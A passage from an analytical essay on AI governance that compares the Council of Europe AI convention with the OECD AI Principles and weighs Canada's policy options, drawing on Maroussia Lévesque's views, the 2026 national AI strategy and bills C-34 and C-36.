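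Lévesque's model makes accountability clearer, at least within one country. If the state is the arbiter, the applicant and the voters know whom to blame when the arrangement fails. But the state must be a fair arbiter, and governments also want investment. After the 2026 AI summit in India, Global Partners Digital's *The AI Governance Void* (2026) criticised the host government's closeness to the companies it was courting. Lévesque knows that governments need limits, and the independent regulators that she and Martin-Bariteau wanted for AIDA would be just as necessary for a state with this central role.

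Lévesque's abstract does not say what happens when several states claim the central role. An American developer, a Canadian company and a German employer can each answer to a different government, and none of those governments can arbitrate for the others. International agreements are one way to deal with this.

### Two international agreements

The Framework Convention and the OECD AI Principles both ask governments to protect human rights when people develop and use AI, but the two work very differently.

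| | Framework Convention | OECD AI Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding on parties once it enters into force | Not binding |
| Private companies | Each party chooses how to address their risks | Addressed directly, but only with recommendations |
| Monitoring | Parties report to a joint conference and need independent oversight at home | The OECD tracks and compares national policies |
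| Status | 21 signatories and one ratification in October 2026; not in force | 47 adherents at the May 2024 revision, including the EU |

The convention covers public authorities and companies that act for them. Each party must also address the risks from other private companies, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database records three different choices so far. Norway will apply the treaty's duties to private actors, Ukraine will take other measures, and the EU will apply the duties through the AI Act. The EU has postponed the act's rules for high-risk uses, so much of what it has promised for private companies isn't yet in effect.

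The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members. The EU's ratification on 15 May 2026 is the only one so far, and it doesn't count towards the three because the EU isn't a member. No EU country has signed separately, so on the current list of signatories the three would have to come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The United States signed in 2024 but hasn't ratified. Some accounts greatly overstate the treaty's support. Kerry and colleagues, for example, wrote in February 2025 that all 46 Council of Europe members and 36 others had signed.

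Governments declare that they adhere to the OECD principles rather than ratifying them. Under the principles, AI developers and users should give people enough information to challenge a result that harms them. The principles apply to more of the world's large economies than the convention does, and governments can revise them without ratification, as they did in 2024.

Lévesque has published no opinion on either agreement, but she has given talks on related subjects. Her CV, Lévesque (2026), lists a 2024 talk on democracy, AI and human rights to the Permanent Council of the Organization of American States, and a 2023 talk on AI governance at a New York event linked to the UN's Global Digital Compact. In 2024 she was also spokesperson for a Harvard working group on the UN's planned AI panel and dialogue. No text of the talks seems to be public, and in September 2025 she still listed the group's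 report as forthcoming. In 2026 she spoke in Mexico City about the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are non-binding and say that states must protect rights, companies should respect them and victims should have a remedy. The titles of these talks show a lasting interest in human rights and companies' responsibilities, but not her conclusions.

Her 2021 paper suggests how she might judge the two agreements, though she might disagree with this inference. She would probably value the convention's rules on remedies, which require parties to ensure that people affected by significant AI decisions can get enough information to contest them. A country could meet part of this duty by adopting her presumption of discrimination. She might object to the choice the convention gives governments over private companies, since her main concern is private power. She would probably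 see the OECD principles as one useful layer among several, but a poor substitute for law.

Su (2022), in *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance*, reviews the argument that companies can co-opt human rights law, a more basic criticism that would apply even to a treaty with many ratifications. Monitoring bodies often turn rights into indicators, which companies can satisfy without changing the practice that caused the harm. Rights that are easy to measure get more attention than others. Companies end up supervising themselves, which is another example of legal endogeneity. Su also discusses the complaint that human rights law does little about the economic inequality behind many AI harms.

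Su replies that the alternatives are often worse. Corporate ethics codes use words such as "fairness" without an agreed meaning, while human rights law has authoritative definitions and can hold both governments and companies legally accountable. Shared rules also make it harder for companies to move to wherever the law is weakest. Human rights can also become law with penalties, and Chatham House gives the example of the EU's data protection regulation, which is based on a right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

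This is a convincing defence of human rights law as a minimum, and Su claims no more than that, recommending "tempered expectations". The defence doesn't answer the complaint about inequality. The risk of co-optation depends largely on whether someone outside the company can test its claims. The presumption of discrimination would help, because a company that refused to explain its system couldn't win just by citing a good score on an indicator it had helped to design.

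## What Canada can do as a middle power

Lévesque calls Canada a middle power, a state that can't set global rules alone but can influence them through alliances, institutions and expertise. Her fullest advice for Canada comes from the podcast interview with Lima-Strong on 6 June 2025. A few weeks earlier, Mark Carney's Liberals had won an election during a trade dispute with the United States.

### Her advice in 2025

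Carney had just set up Canada's first AI ministry. Lévesque saw the ministry as a chance to treat AI as a rights and environmental issue as well as an industrial one, and she expected the government to try again to regulate AI. She wanted the next bill to stand alone, because AIDA was a late addition to a privacy bill, which made it awkward to support one and oppose the other.

She also wanted the government to consult people properly beforehand, especially Indigenous peoples. In her view, Canada arguably has a constitutional duty to consult them and certainly has one under the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Lévesque and Fenwick McKelvey have shared an $80,000 grant for research on Indigenous AI governance since 2025, according to her CV.

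Lévesque's minimum demand was that the bill require independent third parties to verify what companies do. She said that even under the AI Act companies "often grade their own homework", and that AIDA was also very lenient.

She was less sure that Canada could pass such a law while the Trump administration was threatening countries that regulate American technology companies. The United States is Canada's largest trading partner, and she thought Canada would need to diversify its trade "before we can afford to poke the bear". But she also thought time to shape AI regulation was running out, and that if Canada made no rules it would end up under other countries' rules. These views are hard to reconcile, since finding new trading partners takes years, and Lévesque admitted that she had no "silver bullet".

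In the meantime, she suggested, Canada could promote strong voluntary technical standards and give a tax credit to companies that comply. The Toronto company with the hiring tool, for example, might meet a standard for bias testing and claim back part of the cost. Washington would have less to object to because no American company would have to comply.

The tax credit is a clever way around the trade problem, but it gives a rejected applicant no new rights, because the company can do without the money. It would also have little effect on an American developer that pays hardly any tax in Canada. If companies could certify themselves, they would receive public money based on their own assessments, so the credit would need the same independent checks as a binding law.

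Lévesque knows how much depends on who writes a standard. "Standards are where the real decisions get locked in," she said in her January 2026 press release, *Maroussia Lévesque Calls for Stronger, Clearer AI Governance* (ACCESS Newswire).

Her CV lists two other texts on Canadian policy, including a 2025 Toronto Star article headlined "Trump's MAGA (Move Away, Go Abroad) might just be Canada's AI silver lining". She also used the phrase "silver lining" in the podcast, about the chance to bring researchers to Canada. But an editor may have written the headline, and it doesn't show which policies she argued for.

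The other is a 2024 brief to a federal AI consultation. The CV links to a response on the website of Abundant Intelligences, an Indigenous-led research group she works with, so she may not have been its only author. She addressed the brief to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), and it may have been part of the department's consultation on computing capacity that summer, which received more than 1,000 submissions, according to its *What We Heard Report*.

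### What Canada controls

A middle power has several options and can combine them. The last column of this table is based on what Lévesque said in the podcast, though she didn't discuss every option directly.

| Option | What Canada controls | What depends on the US | Has Lévesque endorsed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make its own binding rules | Its laws, regulators and courts | Trade retaliation; whether companies keep offering their products | Yes, with independent verification, but she doubted that robust rules were achievable soon |
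| Align with the EU | How closely its law follows the AI Act | Whether American companies offer Canadians the safeguards they build for Europe | No; she thinks the act gives companies too much leeway |
| Coordinate existing rules and standards | Which foreign assessments it accepts; its own experts in standards bodies | American companies' influence over standards; whether Washington cooperates | In part: she suggested voluntary standards with tax credits |
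| Build computing capacity | Public money, sites and electricity | Chips and much of the cloud market | Yes, if it means greener data centres |
| Attract researchers | Visas, grants and university posts | American salaries, immigration rules and research funding | Yes |

American companies can respond to a binding Canadian rule by restricting their services, as Meta did when it blocked news on its platforms in Canada after Parliament passed the Online News Act. The US government can also cut off foreign access to American AI models. Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* describes how the Trump administration ordered the developer Anthropic to block foreign users from its Mythos model.

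If Canada aligned with the EU, its exporters wouldn't have to follow a second set of rules, but Canada would be copying a law that it has no vote on and that the EU has already amended. Lévesque suggested drawing instead on Canada's reputation for promoting human rights, which she called its "calling card" abroad. Another guest, Renee Black, argued for partnerships with smaller countries that share Canada's values, while Lévesque talked more narrowly about diversifying trade.

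Canada depends on others most for computing capacity. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which Carney's government published in June 2026 as AI for All, cites an estimate that businesses in Canada will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030. The partnerships the government is finalizing would provide 0.85 gigawatts by then, or about 15% of that amount. The government expects very large cloud companies to supply much of the rest, and foreign factories make nearly all the advanced chips.

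Canadian ownership doesn't remove the problem. Policy Options points out that Cohere, a Toronto AI developer with a $240 million federal government deal, is working with CoreWeave, a New Jersey cloud company.

Lévesque's interest in data centres was mainly environmental. She suggested training models in Canada because its cool climate reduces the energy needed for cooling. She was less sure about running the models there for users, who notice delays when a data centre is far away. The government makes a similar case in its strategy, adding that more than 83% of Canada's electricity comes from renewable and other low-emission sources, but it concedes that little power is available today for large AI projects. In Global News' *Ottawa lays out plan for AI data centres as community backlash grows*, AI minister Evan Solomon acknowledged public concern about noise, electricity and water.

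Canada has more freedom to attract researchers, and American policy has helped. Fortune's *Can Canada become the next Silicon Valley amid U.S. trade tensions* (2025) reports that the Canadian government saw an opportunity after the Trump administration put a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which many foreign technology workers use. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Trump is giving us a chance to reverse the brain drain* proposes offering researchers in the US multi-year funding if they move to Canada.

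The 2026 strategy raises the number of publicly funded AI research chairs from 130 to nearly 200. This is close to what Lévesque wanted, though a future American government could win many of the researchers back. She also warned against planning industrial policy separately from regulation, which she thought Canada had been doing.

### Coordination or a new law

Stevenson and da Mota think another Canadian rulebook would do more harm than good. More than 98% of Canada's technology firms are small or micro-sized, and 85% have fewer than ten employees, so few have compliance specialists. Each large market has its own requirements for documents, assessments and audits, and a company that sells in several must pay to meet each set.

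"International Approaches to AI Regulation" proposes that Canada negotiate shared document templates, joint sandboxes that cover several countries' rules at once, and agreements to count an assessment from one market towards approval in another. It describes Canada as well placed to do this because of its work in the G7 and its digital partnership with the EU.

Shared templates would save small companies money with little downside for anyone. Recognising foreign assessments is riskier, because for hiring tools Canada would usually be accepting the self-assessments that Lévesque criticises. It is also too early to recognise assessments of these tools, because companies don't have to produce any until the AI Act's delayed hiring rules apply, although Stevenson and da Mota describe the Act as fully in force.

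Stevenson and da Mota also cite a study of nearly 3,000 start-ups founded by Canadians. Of the high-potential ones launched in 2024, only a third still had their headquarters in Canada. They connect this to the cost of complying with many countries' rules, but a company that moves to California still has to follow European rules if it sells in Europe. The government's explanation, that companies move to the United States for customers and capital, is more convincing.

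They do accept that Canada needs its own rules in some areas, including online harms, Indigenous data rights, the French language and federally regulated industries such as banking. So they disagree with Lévesque mostly about whether Canada also needs a general AI law. She argued in 2021 for combining many regulatory tools, so she might well support coordination alongside such a law, but probably not instead of it.

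A broader objection is that precaution deters investment. If Canada regulates before its competitors, the argument goes, investors will put their money elsewhere, leaving Canada with rules but no industry. A Just Security article that supports stronger AI rules still says that heavy compliance costs have slowed innovation in Europe.

The government reports that Canada ranked fifth in the world for AI venture capital in 2025, with $3.1 billion. Canada had no general AI law at the time, which may have helped, but investors may have cared more about its researchers. Its record therefore doesn't settle whether regulation deters investment.

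Investors also value predictability. Canada's industry minister, Mélanie Joly, told Fortune that people were "looking for stability". This fits Lévesque's earlier point that clear rules help companies plan, although AIDA would have given them little clarity.

Just Security defends Canada's current approach because, in its writers' view, the law limits the government's power over AI. Their main evidence is the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which applies to the federal government's automated decisions about individuals. Officials must assess a system's impact using published criteria, tell people in advance that they will use it, explain its decisions and offer a way to challenge them. The writers contrast this with the US government, which they say often acts through purchasing decisions and export orders made at officials' discretion.

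The contrast is fair, and a government that follows published rules is easier to hold to account. But the directive doesn't cover private companies, which are Lévesque's main concern. Just Security acknowledges that Canada has no clear oversight authority for private AI and relies on companies to comply voluntarily, an arrangement it expects to break down as commercial pressure grows. A citizen denied a benefit by a federal system is therefore better protected than an applicant denied a job by an employer's system.

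### The 2026 strategy and the bills that followed

AI for All is mainly a plan to invest in AI and widen its use. The government wants 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12%. To earn the public's trust, it promises new privacy and online safety laws, $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and a certification programme to help people identify trustworthy products. It has introduced two bills on privacy and online safety, but no successor to AIDA.

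*New professor probes AI's power dynamics*, the Queen's Law article on Lévesque's appointment, quotes her at length about companies that "write the rules, enforce guardrails" and decide which risks matter, but it doesn't mention the strategy or the bills. Her 2025 remarks are a better guide to what she might think of them.

The strategy partly provides the independent verification Lévesque wants. The AI Safety Institute will evaluate models and publish its work, and the certification programme could give companies a reason to meet a standard, as her tax credit would. But the government hasn't said that companies must take part in either, and the tax measures it lists for smaller businesses reward investment in general. The strategy also creates a fellowship to bring technical experts into government, where Lévesque has long wanted more expertise, but these fellows will help departments buy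 and use AI, not regulate it.

Consultation has been a weaker point. The government says it received more than 11,000 submissions on the strategy and heard from First Nations, Métis and Inuit leaders. But the public had only a month to respond, with no extension, as Scassa notes in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*. Organisations and academics protested against the process in an open letter of 6 November 2025, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*. The strategy funds and supports Indigenous-led AI projects, but hearing from Indigenous leaders in a general consultation is not the nation-to-nation process that Lévesque described.

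The human rights lawyer Cynthia Khoo is much harsher about Canada's national AI strategy. She complains that it pays little attention to regulation or human rights and leaves individuals to protect themselves, according to the summary in Citizen Lab's *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026).

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, dates from 10 June 2026. It would impose new safety duties on social media services and AI chatbots and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce them, according to Carters' *Legislation Update* (2026). It would also ban social media accounts for children under 16. The bill was still before the House of Commons heritage committee in early December, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

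Some of the criticism repeats objections made to AIDA. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, objects that the government has left dozens of important questions to later regulations. One member of Parliament replied that answering them all would take a 1,500-page bill. At the committee, OpenMedia asked for a more independent commission (Schuler, *OpenMedia to CHPC*).

Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, followed on 15 June. It would recognise privacy as a fundamental right and add new individual rights and transparency duties, as Gowling WLG's *Bill C-36 timeline of developments* (2026) explains. It also covers automated decision-making but doesn't revive AIDA, according to the AI Governance Tracker. Fines could reach 3% of a company's global revenue. The bill was at second reading in the House of Commons in the summer. It was still pending on 19 September,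 when Rijo (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, expected Parliament to decide on it in the autumn session.

Of the two bills, C-36 does more for someone who wants to contest an automated decision, but it has the same flaw that Lévesque and Martin-Bariteau saw in AIDA. In *Fix Bill C-36*, OpenMedia protests that the bill would move enforcement from the independent Privacy Commissioner to a cabinet-appointed commission that reports to the AI minister. The same minister is responsible for attracting foreign AI investors to Canada.
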